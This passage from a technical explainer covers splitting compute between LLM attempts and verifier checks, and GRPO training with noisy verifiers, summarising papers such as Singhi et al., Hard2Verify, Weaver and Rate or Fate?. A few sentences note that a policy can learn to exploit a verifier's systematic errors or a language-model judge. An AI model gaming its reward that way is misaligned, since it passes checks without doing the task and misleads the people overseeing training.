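If the checks err independently, the vote cuts the false positive rate to 0.7% and raises the true positive rate to 97%. With 24 units, voting still lowers the success rate on the harder problem, because nine attempts seldom include a correct one. With 240 units, it triples the success rate. If every check repeats the first verdict, the extra checks add nothing, and at the smaller budget they use up compute needed for attempts.

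### Counting the cost of checks

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off with real models. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. A copy of the same model, fine-tuned on critiques by GPT-4o, then checked each solution up to 32 times, each time writing a critique that ended in a yes-or-no verdict. Each solution's score was the average probability of "yes" across its checks, and the highest-scoring solution was submitted. The alternative was to spend the whole compute budget on solutions and submit the most common final answer.

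They measured compute as

C = S × (1 + λV)

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. They set λ to 2 for the fine-tuned verifier, whose critiques could be twice as long as the solutions. At that length, a solution with 32 checks costs 65 times as much as a solution alone.

Singhi and colleagues found that the verifier matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But once they counted the compute used for checks, the verifier needed 8 times as much compute as voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%.

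Other models gave similar results. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, checking needed 4 times the compute of voting to match it on AIME 2025 and 16 times to beat it by 2.5%. Checking helped most on hard problems, where the correct answer is often too rare to win a vote. On AIME 2024, it nearly doubled the Llama model's success rate, using 256 times the compute.

The fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model with only a prompt to reach the same success rate. Fine-tuning a verifier once can therefore save a lot of compute on every later problem.

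Voting is a strong alternative to checking only if the developer can tell when two attempts give the same answer. That is easy when the answer is a number but hard when it is a proof or a long program, so these results don't show that checking is a poor use of compute on proofs and long programs.

### How the best split changes with the budget

Singhi and colleagues also looked for the best division between solutions and checks. At each budget they found the numbers of solutions and checks that gave the highest success rate, then fitted a curve to each. For the Llama model, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. The exponents differed between models:

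| Model | Solutions, with 100 times the budget | Checks per solution, with 100 times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 times as many | 6 times as many |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32 times as many | 4 times as many |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24 times as many | 7 times as many |

Most of the compute still goes to checks, and their share grows with the budget, because the total number of checks, S × V, grows faster than the number of solutions. If a developer using Llama-3.1-8B starts with four checks per solution, checking takes 89% of the compute. After a hundredfold increase in compute, there are about 24 checks per solution, and checking takes 98%.

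The exponents can be used to scale up a good split but not to find one. They also come from a single benchmark and from averaging many noisy verdicts. Using fewer than 32 checks per solution usually gave uncompetitive results, but a more reliable verifier might need far fewer checks.

### When repeated checks lower precision

Repeated checks can also make accepted answers less reliable. Iyengar proves that a majority vote of k checks lowers the precision ceiling exactly when

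FPR with k checks / FPR with one check > TPR with k checks / TPR with one check

Voting among judges hurts if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This can happen when the judges miss the same errors.

Suppose 75 of every 1,000 wrong attempts contain a subtle mistake that each judge overlooks two times out of three. Every judge rejects the other 925, so a single judge accepts 50 of the 1,000, an FPR of 0.05. The judges also all accept the same 90% of correct attempts. A majority of nine judges will accept an attempt with the subtle mistake 86% of the time, because most judges usually miss it. The panel's FPR is therefore higher than a single judge's:

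| Rule for accepting an attempt | TPR | FPR | Precision, p = 0.2 | Precision, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts | 0.90 | 0.050 | 82% | 15% |
| Majority of nine, independent errors | 0.999 | 0.00003 | nearly 100% | 99.7% |
| Majority of nine, shared blind spot | 0.90 | 0.064 | 78% | 12% |
| All nine accept, shared blind spot | 0.90 | 0.002 | 99% | 82% |

The last row shows that the majority rule causes the problem here. Each judge detects the mistake a third of the time, but a majority vote discards that evidence. Requiring all nine judges to approve an attempt preserves it. However, if judges also reject correct attempts independently of one another, only 39% of correct attempts would pass all nine, and the policy would need more attempts. If every judge always missed the mistake, no voting rule would help.

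Voting can improve precision even when it raises the FPR. If each judge accepted 60% of correct attempts, with independent errors, a very large panel would accept nearly all of them. True acceptances would rise by two thirds and false ones by half, so precision would improve.

Iyengar tested the condition on verdicts from eight language-model judges, treating each check as a call to a judge picked at random. On MATH-500, replacing one check with a majority vote of nine raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a slightly larger proportional increase for the wrong answers. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The extra checks lowered the precision ceiling on 61% of problems, but mostly they just wasted compute, since the average ceiling hardly moved and the success rate changed by at most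 0.3 points.

On the science questions in GPQA, the same change cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct ones by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 points with 4 attempts and by 4.8 points with 64. Consulting the same panel repeatedly was therefore worthwhile on GPQA but useless on the other benchmark, and a developer could have learned this only by measuring it.

### Planning from a labelled pilot

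Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, turns such measurements into a decision:

1. The developer makes several attempts, typically 8 to 64, at each of a sample of problems, labels them with a trusted check and records the verifier's verdicts.
2. SPLIT estimates how much solve rates vary between problems, how often different models fail on the same ones, how often the verifier errs and how strongly repeated checks agree.
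3. It predicts the success rate of every affordable combination of models, attempts, checks and acceptance thresholds on a list of options.
4. The developer uses the combination with the highest prediction.

To test SPLIT, Iyengar calibrated it on half the problems in each benchmark and compared its choices on the other half with the best choice in hindsight. The tests used attempts and verdicts that other researchers had released, except that Iyengar simulated the verifier in the first two columns below. The numbers are percentage points of success lost:

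| Method | MATH | CodeContests | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Exponents from Singhi and colleagues | 11.95 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Always one check | – | – | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine checks | – | – | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Across all the tests, the best version of SPLIT lost between 0.02 and 0.8 points. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points on at least one test, but the 12-point losses make simple rules look worse than they are. Both rules with those losses chose Llama-3-70B, which needed about 8 units of compute per attempt. With a budget of 4 units, they made no attempts, while SPLIT made three with a smaller model and succeeded 36% of the time. Any developer would have noticed the problem. Iyengar also acknowledges that the exponents were never meant for choosing between models. The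 losses of one to four points on GPQA are a fairer estimate of how much a sensible but untested rule might lose.

SPLIT only needs to rank the options correctly. On MATH, its worst prediction at each budget was off by 11 points on average, but its choices lost only half a point because most of the error was the same for every option.

SPLIT needs a realistic model of how the verifier's errors vary between problems. On SWE-bench Verified, one version let both the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) differ between software issues and vary with issue difficulty. It used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more, and it lost 0.33 points. A version that let the FPR vary but assumed the same TPR for every issue lost 2.36 points, little better than always using a threshold of 0.5. On GPQA, the gain predicted from error rates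 pooled across questions was 10 points for nine checks with 64 attempts, about twice the real gain.

The developer can also save compute by stopping work on a problem once the verifier accepts an attempt. In simulations on CodeContests, this gave about the same success rate with 5% to 25% less compute. Using the saved compute on unsolved problems and choosing each new attempt based on earlier rejections raised the success rate by 0.56 points on average.

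Adding a second model tends to help less than expected. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B mostly failed on the same MATH problems, so mixing them gained only 1.6 points, compared with the 5 they would have gained if their failures had been independent.

SPLIT is less impressive as a forecaster, and doesn't always beat fitting a power law to the pilot's results and extending the curve. With a simulated verifier and up to 8,192 attempts, SPLIT was wrong by 1.9 points on average and the power law by 7.6, because the power law kept predicting growth after success had levelled off. With real tests on programs, SPLIT's advantage was only about half a point. The power law was better at predicting success when the developer submits the highest-scoring attempt (an error of 1.6 points against 3.3). It was also better at predicting coverage (2.6 against 3.3), so a developer who only wants to know how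 coverage will grow doesn't need SPLIT.

### Longer checks or more checks

Three short checks use as much compute as one check three times as long. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the two on difficult mathematics. Experts had spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the solutions were to recent olympiad problems that require a proof. A step counted as correct only if the solution justified it adequately.

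The score was the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps the verifier accepted and the share of incorrect steps it rejected, so a verifier that accepted everything would score zero. When gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, switched from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 59.7 to 70.9. The larger gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 to 74.6, and GPT-5 improved by 12% in relative terms. But when Pandit and colleagues took majority votes over 4 to 16 low-effort checks by gpt-oss-20B, the score hardly changed.

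They suggest that each step has to be examined in turn, so more time per step helps more than several rushed judgements. Shared blind spots would also make extra judgements less useful. The weaker verifiers in the study accepted almost every step, and a majority vote cannot catch a gap that every judge has missed.

This doesn't contradict the gains that Singhi and colleagues got from 32 checks. They ranked solutions by the average verdict, so a solution rejected by a third of the checks would lose to one accepted by all of them. The majority vote in *Hard2Verify* discarded that difference. *Hard2Verify* also measured verdicts on individual steps, and improvements in those may not translate directly into better selection of solutions. Still, a developer using a reasoning model as a verifier should probably try a higher effort setting before running repeated checks.

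### Cheap scores

A scoring model avoids most of the cost of checking, because it doesn't write a critique. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared a scoring model of 1.5 billion parameters with Heimdall, a generative verifier of 32 billion. Both judged solutions to AIME 2025 problems by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. For 32 solutions on one graphics processor, the times were:

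| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Write 32 solutions | 24 minutes |
| Score each solution once | 1.7 seconds |
| Write two critiques of each solution | 57 minutes |

Scoring the solutions took 2% as many arithmetic operations as writing them, and a single round of critiques took over 50% more operations than writing them.

The scoring model was a poor judge by itself. Submitting its highest-scoring solution out of 32 gave 60.8% accuracy, against 66.6% for majority voting. Combining the two worked better than either. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total, which gave 68.8%. The other combination takes the average score for each answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger for rarer answers:

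average score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1)

Here N is the number of solutions and n is the number that gave this answer. This method reached 69.1%. The penalty protects against the failure described in the previous section, in which a rare wrong attempt gets the highest score.

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5 points over voting is less than one problem. The combined method also beat voting by 0.8 to 2.1 points on the three other benchmarks Montgomery and colleagues tried. These gains are modest, but computing the scores takes almost no compute.

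With two critiques per solution, the generative verifier outperformed simple scoring only above about 22 minutes per problem. Scoring had its largest reported advantage, 15.3 points, at a limit of 13.8 minutes. According to the timings, that was enough to write and critique one solution, or to write and score 16. With two more minutes, the generative system could write and critique four solutions, and the gap shrank to 2.8 points. Most of the difference therefore came from the number of attempts rather than the quality of the verdicts.

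A scoring model can also compare the attempts with one another. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small network that reads the policy's internal representations of all the answers together. It scored 16 candidates in 0.006 seconds, while a language model that wrote out a comparison took about 130 seconds. With 64 attempts, it improved accuracy by up to 6% relative to other scoring methods. Because it is fast, the developer can also run it while the policy is still writing and stop once an answer scores high enough. Stopping early matched the other methods' accuracy in less than half the time. The network needs the policy's internal states, so it can't be used with models that a developer can reach only through an outside company's interface.

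### Combining weak verifiers

Many open scoring models and language-model judges are free to download, and a developer may be able to combine them into a verifier better than any one of them. *Weaver*, by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, describes a system that does this with more than 30 verifiers. It converts each verifier's output to a yes or no, drops verifiers that give the same answer too often to be informative, estimates how reliable the rest are, and calculates the probability that each attempt is correct.

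The system estimates reliability mainly from how often the verifiers agree, and uses labels for only 1% of the data, to set thresholds. If two verifiers err independently, they can agree more often than chance only because both respond to whether the attempt is correct. The covariance of their verdicts is then

cov(1, 2) = p × (1 − p) × J₁ × J₂

where J is each verifier's TPR minus its FPR. With a third verifier, the developer can solve for each J separately:

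p × (1 − p) × J₁² = cov(1, 2) × cov(1, 3) / cov(2, 3)

Llama 3.3 70B made 100 attempts at each question in GPQA Diamond. Majority voting selected the right answer for 45.5% of the questions, and Weaver did so for 72.1%. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt, was 82.8%. This overstates what a perfect verifier could achieve by recognizing sound reasoning, because the questions are multiple-choice and an attempt can be correct by guessing. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B had a coverage of 95.2%, presumably because it guessed more widely.

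Running more than 30 verifiers on every attempt takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single 400-million-parameter model to predict the verifiers' combined score. It kept up to 98.7% of the accuracy with 99.97% less compute.

The formula's main weakness is that it assumes verifiers make independent errors. Suppose three verifiers each have a J of 0.5 and half the attempts are correct. If the first two verifiers' errors have a correlation of one third, slightly less than the average Kohli measured among judges, the formula gives each of them a J of 0.71 and the third a J of 0.35. The system would then give the most weight to the two verifiers that tend to make the same mistakes. Redundant verifiers therefore need to be removed, and a labelled sample is still the only reliable way to test the result.

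A developer also can't assume that the 72% will hold for other questions and models. In Iyengar's comparison in the previous section, Weaver did worse on GPQA than a single judge, but the GPQA questions were different and an older Llama model generated the answers.

### Spending the budget without a verifier

If no verifier is good enough, the developer can use the compute to improve the policy on the problem at hand. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model invents programming exercises related to the target problem and writes a reference program for each. Running that program produces the expected outputs for testing solutions. A second copy trains on the exercises with GRPO, then attempts the target problem. The first copy earns the most reward for exercises that the second solves about half the time.

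This method raised the average success rate on a set of competitive programming problems by 35 percentage points, with no verifier for the target problem. Yoshiyama and colleagues found that it fails when the original model has almost no chance of producing a correct answer. It also requires a separate training run for each problem, so it suits a few valuable problems better than a large batch.

### A procedure for dividing the budget

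A developer can combine these findings as follows:

1. Work out the price of an attempt and of each available kind of check, and set a budget per problem.
2. Collect about 32 attempts at each of a sample of realistic problems. Label them with a trusted check, record several verdicts on each, and set half the problems aside.
3. Compare coverage with the success rate of the current selection method. If coverage is low, pay for more attempts or a stronger policy. If coverage is high but success is low, spend the money on verification.
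4. If final answers are easy to compare, start with majority voting and add a cheap scoring model. Pay for written critiques only if they beat this combination at the same total cost.
5. Calculate TPR / FPR for one check, a majority of several, a unanimous panel and a single longer check. Drop any option that costs more without raising this ratio.
6. Try the best few splits on the problems set aside, at the real budget. With 100 problems, a difference of two or three points may be chance, so prefer the cheaper split when results are close.
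7. In use, stop at the first accepted attempt unless the method needs to compare several, and spend the savings on unsolved problems.
8. Repeat the pilot whenever the policy, the verifier or the kind of problem changes.

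## Training when verifier errors behave like random noise

Training tolerates random errors well because, unlike selection, it changes the policy at every step. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the attempt is correct, so the policy cannot learn to cause it. Training with a verifier that makes many random errors will usually still improve the policy, provided the verifier is more likely to accept a correct attempt than a wrong one.

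### Why J decides the direction of learning

GRPO normalizes each attempt's reward using the mean and standard deviation of its group's rewards. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p, and the overall probability that the verifier accepts an attempt, right or wrong, is s. In a large group, the mean reward is then close to s and the standard deviation to σ = √(s(1 − s)).

An accepted attempt has an advantage of (1 − s)/σ and a rejected one has −s/σ. Since the verifier accepts correct attempts at the rate TPR and wrong ones at the rate FPR, the average advantages are

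correct attempt: (TPR − s)/σ

wrong attempt: (FPR − s)/σ

Subtracting one from the other removes s from the numerator and leaves

gap = (TPR − FPR)/σ = J/σ

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived this gap and used it to predict the course of training. In the simplest version of their model, the policy's success rate on a problem changes at each step by

change in p = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

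where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is above zero, the success rate rises towards 100%. If J is zero, it drifts with no trend. If J is negative, the policy unlearns what it knew and its success rate falls towards zero.

The example verifier, whose J is 0.85, gives these gaps:

| Success rate | Gap, perfect verifier | Gap, example verifier | Share of the gap that remains |
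|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 2.50 | 2.05 | 82% |
| p = 0.01 | 10.1 | 3.6 | 36% |

The same errors shrink the gap far more on the harder problem. Only 1% of attempts at it are correct, but the verifier accepts almost 6%, which raises σ from 0.10 to 0.23 and shrinks every advantage. In variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, the gap equals J, so this verifier's errors would reduce it by 15% at every level of difficulty. Those variants also lack the large boost that GRPO gives to rare successes.

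### Why errors that limit selection need not limit training

On the harder problem, 85% of the attempts this verifier accepts are wrong, so selecting from the accepted attempts yields a correct one at most 15% of the time. Training on these verdicts may seem likely to mostly teach the policy to be wrong.

In 1,000 attempts at that problem, the verifier accepts about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, and their advantages total about +199. It rejects the other 940, whose advantages total about −234. The wrong attempts therefore total about −36, and the 10 correct attempts total about +36. A wrong solution that the verifier accepts by luck will probably be rejected the next time the policy writes it, so over many steps the rejections outweigh the mistaken rewards.

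As the policy improves, wrong attempts become rarer, so the verifier's precision rises, and the ceiling on selection rises with it. Precision climbs from 15% to 95% by the time the policy is right on half its attempts, and to 99% when it is right on nine in ten.

Solving Rad and colleagues' equation shows how much longer training takes with the example verifier than with a perfect one:

| Improvement in success rate | Steps needed, relative to a perfect verifier |
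|---|---|
| 1% to 50% | 1.8 times |
| 20% to 50% | 1.2 times |
| 50% to 90% | 1.3 times |
| 90% to 99% | 2.5 times |

False positives slow the start of training, and false negatives slow the end. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, about nine in ten of the attempts the verifier rejects are correct. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. By the same rule, training with the example verifier would take 1.2 times as many steps, which fits the middle rows of the table but is too low for the others.

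### When the delay becomes a permanent loss

These results assume that the verifier's errors are random. If the verifier reliably accepts a particular kind of wrong attempt, the policy can learn to produce it, and J at the start of training no longer predicts the outcome.

The policy must also solve the problem occasionally, because if p is zero, there are no correct attempts to reinforce and p stays at zero. When p is small, progress is slow and erratic. At p = 0.01, the example verifier has only a 14% chance of accepting at least one correct attempt in a group of 16, but a 56% chance of accepting at least one wrong attempt. Most early updates that reward anything therefore reward a mistake. The policy improves only on average over many groups, so a developer who stops early may see little or no benefit.

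Finally, nothing must pull the policy back towards its starting point, as GRPO's penalty for drifting does. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with this penalty, random errors lower the success rate at which the policy finally settles. In their model, training ends where

final odds of success = starting odds × e^(gap/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and the gap is J/σ at the final success rate. Starting from p = 0.2 with β = 1, the policy's success rate would settle at 68% with a perfect verifier and 58% with the example verifier. More training would not remove this difference. A weaker penalty makes it much smaller: at β = 0.5, the policy would reach nearly 100% with a perfect verifier and 98% with the example verifier. As long as J is positive, the policy still ends up better than it started.

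Rad and colleagues' full model allows several kinds of correct solution. As the success rate rises, the kind that is most common at the start eventually replaces the others, even with a perfect verifier.

### Experiments with random flips

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each program against its tests and then flipped some verdicts at random before rewarding the policy. There was no penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Each figure after training is an average over five runs:

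| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

Learning turned into unlearning at a J of about zero, as predicted. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind, so the experiment can't show whether they would eventually have caught up.

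False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J of 0.3. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast errors disappear late in training, but by their own calculation, a verifier with no false negatives should do better at that stage. The gap formula gives a simpler explanation. On a problem the policy solves 13% of the time, the gap is 1.56 when all errors are false negatives and 0.68 when all are false positives. At a success rate of 87%, these figures would swap. False positives are probably more harmful on problems the policy usually fails, and false negatives on those it usually solves.

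It also matters whether errors strike single attempts or whole groups. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 simple Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, with a penalty for responses that contained no code block. They flipped 10% of test results in four different ways:

| What each flip changed | Score after training |
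|---|---|
| Nothing (no flips) | 0.884 |
| Every result for all 16 attempts at a problem | 0.883 |
| One test's results for all 16 attempts | 0.881 |
| All three results for one attempt | 0.863 |
| One test's result for one attempt | 0.852 |

The untrained model scored 0.487, so training kept most of its benefit even with the most damaging flips. The differences between the rows are uncertain because the settings that flipped results for single attempts had only two runs each and the evaluation used 90 problems.

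The way GRPO computes advantages may explain why errors that affect a whole group should be easier to tolerate. Reversing every verdict in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens to 10% of groups, correct updates outnumber reversed ones nine to one, which leaves 80% of the signal on average. When all 16 attempts in a group are wrong, reversing the whole group makes the verifier accept all of them, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the mistake. If the verifier instead misjudges each attempt independently with 10% probability, there is an 81% chance that it accepts at least one, and GRPO then rewards that wrong attempt over the others.

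Plesner and colleagues also tested false positives and false negatives that each affect a whole group at once, independently of each other. With the example verifier's error rates, 85.5% of groups would give the correct update, 14% would give no update because every attempt got the same verdict, and 0.5% would push the policy the wrong way. The average update is 85% of the full signal, which again equals J, but most of the errors only waste a group.

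When Plesner and colleagues flipped more groups, average scores late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean result at flip rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, with a 95% interval at 20% running from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. The best score during training fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. At 50%, the test results carried no information on average, but the policy still improved on its starting score because the penalty for missing code was never flipped.

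In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found similar tolerance in mathematics. When they flipped the rewards for 40% of questions (J = 0.2), Qwen-2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with about 76% with correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen learned nothing when half the rewards were flipped, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, where J is 0.4 and learning should only have slowed.

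El Mansouri and colleagues report much larger losses. They flipped verdicts on single attempts and used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

| Model and benchmark | No flips | FPR 0.1, FNR 0.2 | FPR 0.3, FNR 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
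| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

The two models on GSM8K lost 3.2 and 5.6 points at error rates close to the example verifier's (an FPR of 0.05 and an FNR of 0.15).

The training setup probably accounts for some of the difference from the other studies. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed time, with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Gupta and Joshi add that the main runs had no clipping, the rule that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Restoring it in a short test raised accuracy with noisy rewards by about 6 points. None of this explains why, at a J of 0.3, Llama-3.2-3B lost almost no accuracy while Qwen3-4B lost 27 points. A developer can use J to predict whether training will help, but not to estimate reliably how much accuracy a particular model will lose.

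### When the errors follow the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They replaced correct answers in the training data with wrong answers the model itself had given, rather than flipping verdicts. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The trained policy's coverage also fell below the original model's for any number of attempts above one, so training made the policy worse for best-of-N selection even with a perfect verifier.

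A wrong label causes systematic errors. The verifier rejects every correct attempt at that problem and accepts one particular mistake every time. J is therefore negative on that problem, even if it is high on average across the training set. Because the model already tends to make this mistake, it keeps producing attempts that earn the reward. Random flips, by contrast, spread mistaken rewards across many different wrong answers, so no single one is reinforced for long.

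A verifier with a bad answer key could easily make errors like these, for example if a language model wrote the key and the policy shares that model's misconceptions. More training won't help on the affected problems. The developer has to find and correct the wrong labels.

Policies may still learn something from such data. The 2026 paper *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* sampled 96 responses to each selected problem and used the most common wrong answer as the label. Qwen models improved on new problems even when almost all the labels were wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems. This needn't contradict Zhu and Kang, because a policy can improve on its starting point and still perform much worse than one trained on correct labels.

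Some of these experiments may also have had more correct labels than their designers intended. Gupta and Joshi cite Zhu and Kang's finding that 16.4% of the labels in one supposedly wrong set were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker failed to recognize an equivalent answer.

Some errors that recur on the same problems do relatively little harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which weak tests for MBPP programs raised the policy's training reward by about 8 points without affecting its accuracy on new problems. The share of false positives didn't grow over 800 training steps, so the policy apparently never learned to exploit the tests.

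### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, a simple formula can remove their average effect on the reward:

corrected reward = (verdict − FPR) / J

where the verdict is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. With the example verifier, an acceptance is worth 1.12 and a rejection −0.06. The average is then exactly 1 for correct attempts and 0 for wrong ones, as it would be with a perfect verifier.

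This formula has no effect in ordinary GRPO, which cancels it by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the error-free standard deviation instead. For Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1 lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 75.7%, and the full correction raised it to 77.9%.

In the GRPO variant that skips the division, correcting with a single pair of error rates amounts to multiplying every advantage by 1/J. This strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for drifting, but doesn't make any verdict more accurate. It could explain why, with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 59.8% to 71.0%, above the 65.7% it had reached without any errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization. Alternatively, the error-free run might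 also have done better with a stronger reward, in which case a developer could get much of the benefit by tuning β.

They also tested the correction with real reward models, whose error rates they estimated on about 1,500 labelled examples. It improved accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K and by 0.1 to 1.5 points on programming problems. The estimated rates were a poor guide to which reward model would train better. AceMath-7B-RM had a J of 0.59 and another reward model had a J of 0.46, but without correction both policies became more accurate when trained with the other model. The estimates came from deliberately corrupted solutions, so they may not have matched the error rates on the policies' own attempts.

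Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed two corrections. According to Gupta and Joshi, one uses both error rates and becomes unstable as J approaches zero. The other needs only the false negative rate, which the developer can estimate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the rejected attempts. When a checker rejected correct answers because of their format, this correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, it failed even with the true error rates, because a formula based on average rates can't identify which labels are wrong.

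Some methods simply assume an error rate. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) reduces the weight of advantages that errors could easily have produced. With an assumed rate of 10%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 49% to 54% within 50 steps, while ordinary GRPO levelled off at 51% to 52%. A higher assumed rate gave slower but steadier progress.

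### Recovering rejected correct answers

A developer can also try to correct the verdicts instead of adjusting the reward. TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier from Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), rechecks answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses in the TinyV team's audit were correct. Adding TinyV raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% slower.

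The survey notes that TinyV's own false positive rate is unreported. This rate matters a great deal on hard problems. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 90% of correct answers and no wrong ones, and a second verifier with the example verifier's error rates reviews everything it rejects. If the errors are random, the gaps under ordinary GRPO are:

| Verifier | J | Gap, p = 0.01 | Gap, p = 0.2 | Gap, p = 0.9 |
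|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker alone | 0.90 | 9.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| With a second look at rejections | 0.94 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The second verifier raises J and speeds up learning on problems that the policy usually solves, but it more than halves the gap on the hardest ones. In every 1,000 attempts at those hardest problems, it recovers about one correct answer and lets through about 50 wrong ones. A developer could restrict it to problems where the rule-based checker already accepts a fair share of attempts. The policy can also exploit a language model used as a verifier, a risk that a strict answer matcher mostly avoids.

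### Why random rewards sometimes seem to work

If J is zero, the reward contains no information about correctness and the policy shouldn't improve. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

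Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12, but a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because 20% more would be 1.08. Clipping can therefore cut off decreases in the probability of likely tokens but not increases, so even random rewards push the policy towards what it already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in the style of computer code, and if that works better than its other approaches, doing it more often raises its score. Other researchers argue that this effect is too small to matter and that the models were already strong.

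Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems before this training began. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have seen. Correct rewards produced clear gains, while random and wrong rewards produced at most small, unstable gains.

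Contamination probably does not fully explain these gains. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards also helped both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two kinds of logic problem they were already good at, but not on harder ones. Lv and colleagues found similar evidence when they rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B only for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, whether or not its answers were right. The model still exceeded 70%, so most of the improvement must have come from abilities it already had.

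This makes it hard to tell how much noise training can tolerate. If a model improves by 20 points with a useless reward, it will also appear to tolerate a very inaccurate verifier. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model, although not all used the version that had memorized MATH-500. Rad and colleagues' programming experiment is easier to interpret, because training at a J of zero produced a gain of only 0.6 points.

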